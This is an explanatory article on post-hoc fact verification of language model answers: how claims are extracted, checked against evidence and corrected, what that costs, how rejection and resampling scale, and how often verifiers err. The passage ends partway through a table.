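# Post-hoc fact verification of language model outputs: its costs, how errors combine, and verification during generation

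## What does checking an answer after it is written involve?

Post-hoc fact verification checks for false statements in an answer after a language model has finished writing it. A separate system picks out the factual statements, looks for evidence about each one, and decides whether the evidence supports it. Depending on the outcome, the reader gets the original answer, a corrected version, a new answer, or no answer. Most researchers now follow a procedure that dates from 2023, when it was used to measure how often models get facts wrong. Companies have since added related checks that run before their models' answers reach customers.

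The generator is the language model that writes the answer, and a draft is one complete, unchecked answer. A claim is a single statement in a draft that can be true or false and that someone could check against evidence. The verifier is any system that accepts, rejects or scores a claim or a draft. Verification is post-hoc if it starts only after the draft is complete.

### How a false sentence gets written

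A generator writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called decoding picks one token and adds it to the text, and the generator repeats the computation on the longer text. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. *FASTDC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four runs that have all reached the words "The capital is". Three draw "Paris" next, and the fourth draws "Lyon".

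Nothing in this loop checks the text against the world. Facts affect the output only through the token probabilities, which reflect the model's training text. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two sentence openings to show when this works. After "Lionel Messi is a", the token "footballer" is likely to get a high probability and "carpenter" a low one, because Messi appears so often in the training text. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions. The generator still produces a profession, and the sentence reads as well as the one about Messi.

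Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called "hallucinations", and the paper traces them to both stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text, but birthdays follow no pattern from which it could infer the ones it has barely seen. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong at this stage. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher.

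### From draft to verdicts

Take a short draft about an invented person:

> Ingrid Solvane was a Norwegian geologist, born in Bergen in 1921. She studied at the University of Oslo and became a professor there in 1958. She spoke five languages, and her maps of Svalbard were a gift to every sailor.

The verifier first splits the draft into claims, because whole sentences are too coarse a unit to check. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 separate facts per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that the evidence supported with facts it did not.

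Some of the draft should never become a claim, such as the opinion that the maps were a gift to sailors, which no search can settle. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only statements that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it, and leaves out advice, fiction and subjective opinion. The last sentence about Solvane mixes praise with a checkable fact. To handle such sentences, the extraction method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite them so that only the verifiable part remains, here that Solvane made maps of Svalbard.

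Each claim must then make sense on its own. The verifier can't usefully search for "She became professor there in 1958" until it has replaced "she" and "there". Other missing context is harder to handle than pronouns. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashes with a host's free-market views on a podcast about electric vehicles. Shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim looks complete. But a search might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare, and the verifier would then call the claim false, although nothing it found contradicts the original sentence. They therefore treat context as necessary if adding it would change the verdict.

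The next step is to retrieve evidence. Song and colleagues use each claim as a Google query and keep up to ten results. Suppose the search for Solvane finds one relevant page, an obituary from the university. A language model then compares each claim with the obituary and assigns a label.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | What the obituary contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid Solvane was Norwegian. | the same | supported |
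| Ingrid Solvane was a geologist. | the same | supported |
| Ingrid Solvane was born in Bergen. | the same | supported |
| Ingrid Solvane was born in 1921. | the same | supported |
| Ingrid Solvane studied at the University of Oslo. | the same | supported |
| Ingrid Solvane became professor at the University of Oslo in 1958. | professor there from 1963 | contradicted |
| Ingrid Solvane spoke five languages. | nothing | inconclusive |
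| Ingrid Solvane made maps of Svalbard. | the same | supported |

The usual summary figure is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, which here is six out of eight, or 75%. That figure depends partly on how finely the verifier splits the draft. If it had separated the professorship from its date, the obituary would have supported seven claims out of nine, and the same draft would have scored 78%. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be divided until it yields "California exists".

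Many verifiers also merge the last two labels and report only "supported" or "unsupported", which hides the difference between contradicted and inconclusive claims. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted nine (2.8%), and were inconclusive for the other 135 (about 42%). With merged labels, 144 claims would be labeled "unsupported", although the search results contradicted only nine of them.

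### Supported by what?

A claim that the evidence supports may still be false. The labels in the table only describe how the draft compares with an obituary. If the obituary misprints Solvane's year of birth, the verifier will pass a draft that repeats the error. Min and colleagues chose "supported" over "true" because they thought truthfulness should depend on a source that the user trusts. Their definition also assumes that the source does not contradict itself and that nobody could reasonably dispute whether it supports a given fact. Biographies and Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but news analysis or medical advice presumably would not.

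The evidence can also concern the wrong person. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search could return a page about a building architect named John Miller, and the verifier would report that the claim is supported. A verifier can also wrongly reject a claim because the source omits a true but minor fact, which may well be the case for the claim that Solvane spoke five languages.

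Verifiers differ mainly in what they compare a claim with. Those that follow the steps above use outside evidence from an encyclopedia or the open web, so they can catch an error that the generator would repeat every time. However, they depend on the search finding the right page.

Other verifiers use no outside source and instead compare several answers from the same generator. Manakul and colleagues generate up to 20 further answers to the same question and, in one version of their method, ask a language model whether each new answer supports each sentence of the original. "Yes" scores 0 and "no" scores 1, and a high average marks the sentence as a likely hallucination. The method relies on invented details varying from one answer to the next while well-learned facts stay the same. It would have worked on Kalai's birthday, where three attempts gave three different dates. It can't detect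 a mistake that the generator makes consistently, because it measures only whether the answers agree.

A groundedness check is narrower because it compares the draft only with documents that the operator supplies, typically the same ones the generator had. In an example from the documentation for Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* service, a customer asks about the current interest rate. The draft gives 5%, the supplied document gives 4.5% as of July 2024, and the service changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the service has replaced a correct answer with an outdated one. Microsoft therefore advises companies that use the service to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

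### Four responses to a bad verdict

After the claims are labeled, the operator needs a rule for accepting or rejecting the draft. A strict operator might reject any draft with even one unsupported claim, while a more lenient one might set a minimum for factual precision. The system can respond to a draft that falls short in four ways.

A checking system can withhold the answer and may pass the case to a person. Li and colleagues mention that the bank BNY has several models analyse financial statements independently and sends disagreements to human reviewers.

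It can delete the claim that failed the check and leave the rest. For Solvane, it would delete the mention of the five languages. Deletion suits claims with no evidence for or against them, since there is nothing to base a correction on.

A checking system can also revise the text. Evidence that contradicts a claim often contains the right answer, which a language model can use to correct the claim, for example by changing 1958 to 1963. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) combines revision with deletion. Its verifier labels each claim true, false or unverified. A second model receives the false claims with the evidence against them, and the unverified claims marked for removal, then rewrites the draft. The cycle repeats until factual precision reaches a set threshold or stops improving. In the paper's worked example, precision rises from 0.42 to 0.93, and one incorrect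 claim remains in the final text.

Or it can resample, discarding the draft and generating new ones until the verifier accepts one or the system reaches a limit. This would discard Solvane's six supported claims along with the two bad ones, and the next draft might get all of them right or make new mistakes. Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, treat regenerating the whole answer after a bad verdict as the simplest traditional approach and compare their own method against it.

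### From a measuring tool to a filter

Min and colleagues built FActScore to grade models, not to block their outputs. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, then paid annotators to split the answers into short facts and check each against English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, whose scores came within two percentage points of the human ones.

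SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method beyond Wikipedia by searching Google for evidence. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE kept FActScore's splitting instructions almost unchanged and added steps to rewrite vague references and drop irrelevant claims. Song's group found that the relevance step also dropped claims worth checking. Their own system, VERISCORE, uses the neighbouring sentences when it extracts each claim, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

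Later work has mostly rearranged these parts. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the 2023 method with the same assumptions. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, trained one model to split and judge in a single pass, mainly for speed. *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) still used VERISCORE's sequence of extraction, retrieval and judgment, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, describe splitting, retrieving and judging as the pipeline that existing evaluation relies on, but object that the splitting introduces noise. They therefore keep simple sentences whole and break up only the complicated ones.

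AI companies use the approach to report on their own models. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on FActScore's prompts and reported a hallucination rate of 1.0% for the reasoning version with web browsing. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a grading model with web access checked answers to deliberately difficult prompts for factual errors. OpenAI measures the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one, and reports error rates roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. In these evaluations, the grading measures errors but does not change what users read.

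According to Microsoft's launch description of the correction feature, its groundedness service marks the segments of a draft that the supplied documents do not support and, if the customer turns on the options, explains each mark and rewrites the text. A fast mode returns only a yes-or-no result, for applications that cannot wait. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, the company promised closer agreement with the source documents but did not guarantee perfect results.

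### When the verifier is wrong, and when it could check sooner

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false accept is a false claim or wrong draft that it passes, and a false reject is a true claim or correct draft that it turns down. Suppose that Solvane was in fact born in 1912, that she did speak five languages, and that the obituary is otherwise right. The draft's birth year is then a false accept, and the claim about languages is a false reject if the system treats inconclusive claims as failures. One of the six claims the verifier accepted is wrong, so the residual error, meaning the share of accepted claims that are false, is one in six. The draft contained two false claims and the verifier accepted one of them, so it missed half the errors. Published figures can refer to either the residual error or the share of errors missed.

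In-loop verification checks an answer while it is still being written, and the result affects what the generator writes next. The part of an answer written so far is its prefix, and a verifier that judges prefixes is called a prefix verifier or, in many papers, a process verifier. Ko and colleagues check each sentence as it appears and rewrite it if it fails, so their method would correct the date of Solvane's professorship to 1963 before the sentence about languages was written. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses an idealised version, in which a checker corrects any deviation in the prefix before generation continues. Terminology varies between papers. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues count sampling many answers and ranking them as correction during generation, but this is post-hoc if classified by when checking starts, because the ranking model receives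 only finished drafts.

Interest in checking sooner comes from three complaints about post-hoc verification. First, it wastes computation, because the generator keeps producing what *Physics of Language Models* (2024) calls "useless tokens" after a mistake that will ruin the draft. Second, the verifier makes its own errors, which combine with the generator's. Third, the result comes too late to guide the writing. Ko and colleagues argue that by then an early mistake may already have led to others later in the text.

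## How much does checking cost, and how much work is thrown away?

The complaint about wasted computation covers both running the verifier and generating text that it rejects. Running the verifier takes time and money on every draft, good or bad. Generation is wasted only when a draft fails, and the waste ranges from almost nothing to thousands of drafts per answer.

### Sixty calls to check one answer

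Rajendhran and colleagues measured VERISCORE's work on answers that averaged 14 sentences and 23 claims. VERISCORE calls one model for each sentence to extract its claims, then sends a search query and calls another model to judge each claim. That makes 14 + 23 + 23 = 60 calls per answer and takes about 100 seconds, roughly 83 for the models and 21 for the searches.

Checking is slow partly because the verifier has to read so much. In the same data, the answers averaged 300 to 370 tokens, while the evidence for each was about 4,000 tokens long. The price is less of a problem than the delay. The 23 searches cost less than two cents. For the judging step, *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports a cost of $149.82 for 27,751 requests to a GPT model, each checking one claim from a medical answer. That is about half a cent per claim, or 12 cents for an answer with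 23 claims.

VERIFASTSCORE, which Rajendhran's group trained as a replacement, saves time by using whole sentences as search queries, so an answer needs 14 searches instead of 23. It also puts all the search results and the answer into one prompt, and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters writes out the claims and their labels in a single pass. Searching takes 13.5 seconds on average, and the model takes 9.5. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speedup, but its average times (104.4 seconds against 23.0) give a factor of about 4.5. The larger figure may be an average of the speedups for individual answers, though the paper doesn't explain the gap.

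VERIFASTSCORE is faster than VERISCORE but doesn't always agree with it. It assigned the same label to 66% of VERISCORE's claims, assigned a different label to 17.6%, and missed 15%. The two systems' scores correlated at 0.80 for whole answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 language models. Individual disagreements partly cancel out in an average, so they matter less for ranking models than for filtering answers, where each label decides what happens to a claim. Missed claims are a particular problem for a filter because they reach the reader unchecked. In a manual review of 21 answers, VERIFASTSCORE missed claims in 29% of them, and in half of those cases it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

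Merging the steps seems to work only up to a point. When the same researchers trained a model to give a score directly, without listing any claims, it reached only 45% accuracy on new answers, and they dropped the idea.

With the model calls merged, searching takes up 59% of the remaining time. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted the searches that different verifiers make per answer: 106.9 for SAFE, 35.9 for FActScore's method, 19.2 for VERISCORE and 15.6 for VERIFASTSCORE. Many of these searches return pages the system has already retrieved, because claims about the same person lead to the same sources. EAVer makes only 3.1 searches per answer. It groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only for groups that contain a claim it is unsure about, and keeps short notes on the evidence for later claims. It also scored higher overall than the other search-based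 verifiers on both benchmarks.

But skipping searches has its own risk. EAVer's verdicts on the claims it was most confident about were right 85.1% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong, and many of those claims never triggered a search. FaStFact, one of the baselines in *ElementCheck*, uses a similar confidence test to avoid searches.

The counts for EAVer leave out calls to language models, which are the larger expense in VERISCORE. *FaaF* (Katranidis and Barany, 2024) reduced these calls by giving the model a form with one field per claim, so that it could fill in every verdict in a single call. This cut calls and output tokens by a factor of more than five. The answers had 5.6 claims on average, so this is roughly the reduction to expect from replacing one call per claim with one call per answer.

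### What correction adds to the wait

A researcher who is grading models can wait 100 seconds per answer, but a customer with a question usually can't. Li and Flanigan (2025), in *RAC*, measured how much longer an answer takes when a system checks and corrects it before delivery. They compared four methods:

- RARR writes questions about each sentence, searches for each question and revises the text repeatedly.
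- CRITIC goes through three rounds of searching and revising.
- EVER generates and corrects one sentence at a time, so it is an in-loop method.
- RAC, their own method, searches once using the original question, splits the draft into claims, and corrects the text once.

In the table, *s* is the number of sentences in the answer and *q* is the number of questions that RARR writes per sentence. Time and tokens are multiples of what the same generator uses with retrieved documents but no correction.

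| Method | Calls that generate the answer | Correction rounds | Retrieval calls | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1× | 1× |
| RARR | 1 | 1 | *s* × *q* | 70× | 21× |
| CRITIC | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10× | 21× |
| EVER | *s* | 2 | 3 × *s* | 150× | 13× |
| RAC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.9× | 3× |

The second column counts only the calls that generate the answer, not those that extract, verify and correct claims. This is why RAC matches uncorrected generation on calls and retrieval but takes almost four times as long.

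Whether correction is worth the wait depends on how good the draft was. For biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote without retrieved documents, factual precision was 78.9% before correction. RARR raised it to 79.6%, CRITIC to 85.2%, RAC to 88.2% and EVER to 93.3%. When the generator had retrieved documents, precision was already 93.4% before correction. RAC raised it to 93.7%, which is within the margin of error, and RARR lowered it to 85.5%. Li and Flanigan ran the competing methods themselves, so the comparison may favor their own method, RAC. Still, giving the generator good documents seems to have achieved most of what correction could, in a fraction of the time.

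### How many drafts does a strict rule use up?

The second cost depends on what the system does with a draft that fails. Consider the strictest version: one false claim rejects the whole draft, and the generator starts again. Assume that the verifier never makes a mistake, that each draft has *n* claims, and that each claim is true with probability *p*, independently of the others. A draft passes only if all its claims are true. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the pass rate is

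*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*.

Let *E* be the average number of drafts the system generates. It always generates at least one. With probability 1 − *pⁿ* that draft fails and the system starts over, which takes another *E* drafts on average. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *pⁿ*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*pⁿ*.

| Chance that a claim is true | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% pass, 1.1 drafts | 82% pass, 1.2 drafts | 67% pass, 1.5 drafts |
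| 95% | 60% pass, 1.7 drafts | 36% pass, 2.8 drafts | 13% pass, 7.8 drafts |
| 90% | 35% pass, 2.9 drafts | 12% pass, 8.2 drafts | 1.5% pass, 68 drafts |

Doubling the length of the answer squares the average number of drafts and doubles the length of each one. At 95% accuracy per claim, the model generates about 56 claims to get one accepted answer with 20 claims, and about 311 to get one with 40. The amount of checking also grows, because the verifier has to examine every draft. It can stop at the first false claim, which at 95% accuracy means checking about 13 of 20 claims per draft on average. This calculation leaves out false rejects, which would further increase the number of drafts.

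Most of the claims the system throws away are true. With 20 claims at 95% accuracy, a rejected draft contains on average 18.4 true claims and 1.6 false ones.

The number of discarded drafts depends heavily on the generator. At the 58.3% factual precision that Min and colleagues measured for ChatGPT in 2023, a draft with 20 claims would pass about once in 49,000 attempts, so resampling under a strict rule would be hopeless. At the 1.0% hallucination rate that OpenAI later reported for GPT-5 with web browsing, it would take 1.2 drafts on average to get one that passes. Discarded drafts are therefore a much weaker objection to current models than to those of 2023, at least on easy subjects. On hard questions or in very long answers, many drafts would still fail, because the chance of passing is the per-claim precision raised to the power of the number of claims.

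### When errors come in clusters

Real claims are not independent, and when errors cluster in a few bad drafts, a strict rule discards fewer drafts than *pⁿ* predicts. Suppose the generator gets everything right in four drafts out of five, but in the fifth it confuses the subject with a namesake and gets a quarter of the claims wrong. Average accuracy is still 95%, but about 80% of drafts pass instead of 36%, and the average number of drafts needed to get one that passes falls from 2.8 to 1.25.

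Differences in difficulty between questions can raise the average number of drafts needed, even when average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the generator is always right on half of the questions and 90% accurate per claim on the other half, so that average accuracy is again 95%. With 20 claims per draft, 56% of first drafts pass, compared with 36% when accuracy is the same on every question. But the easy questions need one draft each and the hard ones need 8.2 on average, so the overall average rises from 2.8 drafts to 4.6. An operator who looked only at the overall pass rate would underestimate the computation needed, because the hard questions use most of it.

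In the worst case, the generator makes the same mistake in every draft. If it has learned a wrong birth year, for example, no draft passes, and the system resamples until it reaches its limit. Any operator who resamples needs to set such a limit and decide what happens when the system reaches it.

### Repairing a draft instead of replacing it

Deletion and revision avoid the exponential growth because they treat each claim separately. If a draft has 20 claims at 95% accuracy, one is false on average. The system generates one draft, checks all 20 claims, and either deletes the false one, leaving 19, or corrects it. An answer twice as long has twice as many claims to check and correct, so the work doubles.

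Repairing an answer by deleting claims shortens it and may remove the fact the user asked for. Revising claims instead can introduce new errors, as Li and Flanigan found when they "corrected" claims that were already right. For drafts based on retrieved documents, they therefore added a verification step and corrected only the claims it found false.

Rewriting can also be wasted. *Arbitrage* (2025) examined a setup in which a small model drafts the steps of a solution, a scoring model rejects weak steps, and a larger model rewrites them. When the scoring model sent 70% of steps to the larger model, about 40% of all steps, or more than half of those rewritten, were rewritten with no gain in quality, either because the original step was essentially correct or because the larger model did no better. The setup involves reasoning steps rather than factual claims, but a fact checker that sends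 good sentences to be rewritten would waste work in the same way.

### A complete workflow, timed

The most detailed recent measurements come from FastDC, a system that Li and colleagues built to run checking and correction faster. It starts with a workflow like the methods above. For each question, the generator writes an answer and, at the same time, ten extra answers for comparison. A detector then scores the answer by combining how low a probability the generator assigned to its words with how much the extra answers differ from it in meaning. If the score stays below a threshold, the user gets the original answer.

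Otherwise the answer goes to correction. The model writes three sets of search questions, and the system retrieves passages for them. The model then checks the answer against each piece of evidence in turn and decides whether it needs a change. These checks have to run one after another because an edit may alter the text to be checked next.

Li's group ran 256 questions through this workflow on a single graphics processor, using the model Qwen2.5-14B. Longer answers went to correction much more often: 55.5% of paragraphs of about 120 words did, compared with 14.4% of one-sentence answers. In the table, "standard" and "FastDC" make the same checks and corrections and differ only in how the computation runs.

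| | Short, standard | Short, FastDC | Long, standard | Long, FastDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to final answer | 11.4 s | 7.5 s | 46.6 s | 38.0 s |
| Time within which 95% of answers finish | 53.9 s | 28.9 s | 100.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Processor time for all 256 questions | 147 s | 94 s | 428 s | 318 s |
| Answers completed per second | 2.44 | 3.78 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

These waiting times include queueing, since the processor handled up to 32 questions at once. The mean also doesn't show how much the wait varied between answers. Most short answers skip correction, but one in twenty took longer than 53.9 seconds in the standard version, presumably because they went through correction.

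Part of the reduction in computation comes from sharing it between answers. While several of the eleven answers still have the same opening words, FastDC computes the next-token probabilities once for all of them, then draws each answer's next token separately. This removed 29.3% of the token computations for short answers but only 6.7% for long ones, whose wording has more chances to diverge. Sharing during detection raised the number of short answers completed per second by 17.4%.

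FastDC also stops generating extra answers once they can no longer change the detector's decision. The detector multiplies the first answer's improbability score by the average difference in meaning, which lies between 0 and 2. The threshold for short answers is 0.083. If the improbability score is 0.04, the product can't exceed 0.08 whatever the extra answers contain, so the system can cancel any still running. In less clear cases, it waits for a few to finish and recalculates the highest and lowest possible scores. Early stopping added another 8.1% to the rate for short answers but did not consistently reduce processor time. For long answers, it cut processor time by 5.7%.

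For long answers, FastDC's largest gain came from two changes combined. A corrected answer repeats much of the original, so the first change was to propose stretches of existing text and let the model confirm several tokens at once. On its own, this reduced the rate by 16.1%, because it interfered with the ordinary one-token-at-a-time generation running on the same processor. The second change separated the two kinds of work, which raised the rate by 35.7% and left it about 14% higher than before either change.

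These savings don't have to change the answers. On a second set of 256 questions, with a setting that removes small numerical differences between runs, both versions made identical decisions and returned identical text. But both versions check and correct, and Li and colleagues did not time the model answering the same questions without checking. Their results therefore show that better engineering can remove about a third of a checking workflow's processor time for short answers and a quarter for long ones, but not how much the workflow adds to plain generation. RAC's factor of 3.9 measures that addition for a different workflow.

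### Giving up on weak drafts early

A system that can tell a draft is going badly does not have to finish it. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this. Best-of-N generates N complete answers and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. The paper's version starts far more answers than the processor's memory could hold if all of them ran to the end. Whenever memory is nearly full, it scores the unfinished answers and drops the worst. Ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match its results on one. However, the scoring model predicted which answers people would prefer and could not check facts.

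Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a network to read the generator's internal state after each token and estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. Generation stops when the estimate falls below a threshold, on average within the first half of the answer. Phi-3 answered 16% of olympiad mathematics problems correctly. When the system abandoned 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% under the best competing rule. The network is so small that running it adds almost no computation.

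Stopping early can also discard useful work. Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026), in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*, studied systems that generate many solutions to a problem and choose an answer by vote, giving more weight to solutions the model was confident about. Weighting by confidence over the whole solution raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points, while using only roughly the first fifth raised it by 0.91 points, about half the benefit for 22% of the tokens. Their method therefore starts many solutions and finishes only the most promising 30%, and it generally beat finishing every solution on the same token budget. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), however, a method that cut off low-confidence solutions reached 76.89% accuracy, while one that started fewer solutions and finished all of them reached 79.54% with the same number of tokens.

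All of these experiments except Sun's use problems with a checkable final result, mostly in mathematics, where an early mistake tends to invalidate everything after it. In factual text, the early part may be less useful for predicting later errors. If claims were independent, as the *pⁿ* calculation assumes, an error-free first paragraph would not help predict whether the second had errors, and early abandonment could act only on errors already in the text.

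There is some evidence that factual errors give early signs. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector that uses the generator's internal state on multi-step answers to exam questions. It measured the detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. With only the first 5% of the answer, the AUROC was just 4.9 percentage points lower than with the full answer. The detector also has access to the question, so much of its signal may come from the question's difficulty.

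*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a monitor that flags false names and other false details, such as "Zurich" as the capital of France, as the generator produces them. It flagged errors within about one token and saved an average of 18.4 tokens on answers with hallucinations, which is small compared with the 300-token answers in VERISCORE's data. Of the tokens it flagged, 71.8% belonged to a false detail, and it flagged 68.4% of all the tokens that did. A system that stopped at every flag would therefore abandon some good drafts, and *PoP* cautions that false interruptions and restarts have to be counted against the saving.

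### Smaller verifiers and fewer checks

A small model can serve as the verifier. *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024) checks answers against retrieved documents with compact models trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. These models are fast because they return a score instead of generating text. The verifier in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has 435 million parameters and needs less than a gigabyte of memory. A larger model runs once to split the answer into claims, without needing to read the source document, and the small verifier then compares each claim with up to 31 sections of the source.

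*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) replaced the judging model in a multi-step checker with a small classifier, which cut the time for a set of question-answering examples from about eight hours to ten minutes. The most accurate version of the classifier, which adds a further check, was right in 82.2% of cases, but its judging time is listed as one hour. Small verifiers like this also need to be given the right documents, so they can replace VERISCORE's judging step but not its search step.

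A system can also save work by not checking answers to requests that usually involve nothing to look up, such as those for a poem or a piece of code. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that directs queries to different models and runs a classifier before its hallucination detector. The classifier marks 40–60% of queries as non-factual, which reduces the average detection work per query by the same proportion. Any factual question that it marks as non-factual goes unchecked.

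For short factual questions, a system may not need even the ten extra answers in FastDC's workflow. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, generated a single answer and measured how concentrated the generator's probabilities were at the first meaningful token. If one token is much more probable than the others, the answer is more likely to be right. On two sets of trivia questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this worked as well as or slightly better than generating ten more answers and comparing their meanings. Combining the two signals helped little, which suggests that the extra answers mostly reveal uncertainty already present in the first token's probabilities. The method is weaker on long answers, where one token can't show whether each of 20 claims is right, and on falsehoods that the generator produces with high confidence.

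## How often are fact verifiers wrong, and why?

Verifiers make more mistakes when they have to do more of the work. The best verifier in a 2025 comparison scored 88.7 out of 100 when given a single claim and the document needed to judge it. In a 2026 test, systems that also had to pick out the statements and search the web scored between 71 and 75. Several systems did barely better than chance when judging long answers as a whole. These scores come from different test sets and measures, so only the general decline means much.

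Most of the figures below are balanced accuracies, which average the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, however few unsupported claims the test contains. The 88.7 is a macro-F1 score, which also drops when a verifier gives a label to claims it doesn't fit. For each label, it combines recall (the share of claims the label fits that received it) with precision (the share of claims given the label that it fits), then averages the results across labels.

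Test sets usually record whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. In the results below, a false accept is therefore an unsupported claim that the verifier accepted, and a false reject is a supported claim that it rejected.

### Claims that go missing or lose their context

Errors can first arise when a verifier splits an answer into claims, before it checks any of them. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) applied two splitting methods to an answer about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet. The answer ended with the statement that the jet's success would depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. FActScore's method turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which names neither the aircraft nor what the factor affects, so a search for it is unlikely to find anything useful. VERISCORE's method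 produced clear claims about delays, budget and engines, but left out the factors.

Wang and colleagues measured what share of checkable sentences received any verdict. Averaged over three test sets, ElementCheck covered 78% to 94% of them and VERISCORE covered 56% to 88%, depending on the language model running each system. VERISCORE's figures may be too low, because a claim counted only if a similarity program could match it to its original sentence.

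Invented content seems to harm verification more than missing content does. ElementCheck guides its check with pairs of things that a sentence connects, such as a scientist and a discovery. When Wang's group randomly deleted half of the pairs, balanced accuracy only fell from 71.3% to 71.2%, but adding false pairs at a rate of 10% lowered it to 61.1%. The verifier still receives the full sentence, so it can recover a missing pair, but a false pair makes it check for a connection that isn't in the sentence.

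Some statements in the test sets have also lost the context needed to check them. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 test sets and had a language model remove those that nobody could check as written. The model removed about 42%, including "Employees have 52 days to accept", which doesn't identify the employer or the offer. The filter was deliberately strict, so the true share of uncheckable statements is probably lower.

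### Evidence that is missing, outdated or contradictory

One answer in Wang's test data states that Paula Radcliffe used caffeine gels when she set the marathon world record in 2003. The evidence doesn't establish this, so the correct label is "inconclusive". The claim may still be true, like the one about Solvane's five languages.

Other claims are true only for a while. In one test set, Seo's group found a statement that gave an average rating of four stars from three reviews. A fourth review would make the statement outdated, but a page saved before then would still support it.

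The evidence needed to check a claim about breaking news may not exist yet. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied Twitter rumours using only news articles from within two days of each event. It split 399 complex rumours into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators could not settle 34% of these from the articles. The paper notes that such claims usually get resolved within hours or days, so a verdict of "inconclusive" can be right at first and wrong a few days later.

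Sources can also disagree. If one page dated Ingrid Solvane's professorship to 1958 and another to 1963, ElementCheck would search for further evidence and, if the conflict remained, label the claim inconclusive. The claim would then fail even if it were true. *QuanTemp* (2024), a test set of numerical claims, identifies partly incorrect claims as particularly difficult, because the verifier needs evidence for one part and against another.

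Retrieving more text does not necessarily help. With ten search snippets per sentence, GPT-4o-mini rejected 16% of the unsupported sentences in Wang's data. With twenty snippets it rejected 11%, and with passages from full web pages 9%. The researchers suggest that the extra text contained irrelevant material that interfered with the model's judgment. A second search aimed at the unresolved parts of a sentence raised the share of unsupported sentences rejected from 16% to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences accepted from 95% to 89%.

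### Wrong verdicts on good evidence

Seo's group gave each verifier the statement and the relevant document, so it did not have to search for evidence. They tested 12 general-purpose language models and MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for fact-checking, on 1,749 examples. After they corrected the labels, OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt scored highest, at 88.7. Without the examples it scored 85.4. MiniCheck scored 81.2 and fell furthest behind on statements that required several steps of reasoning.

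The researchers also classified 68 wrong verdicts from four other models. Each came with an explanation convincing enough that three automated judges approved its reasoning.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
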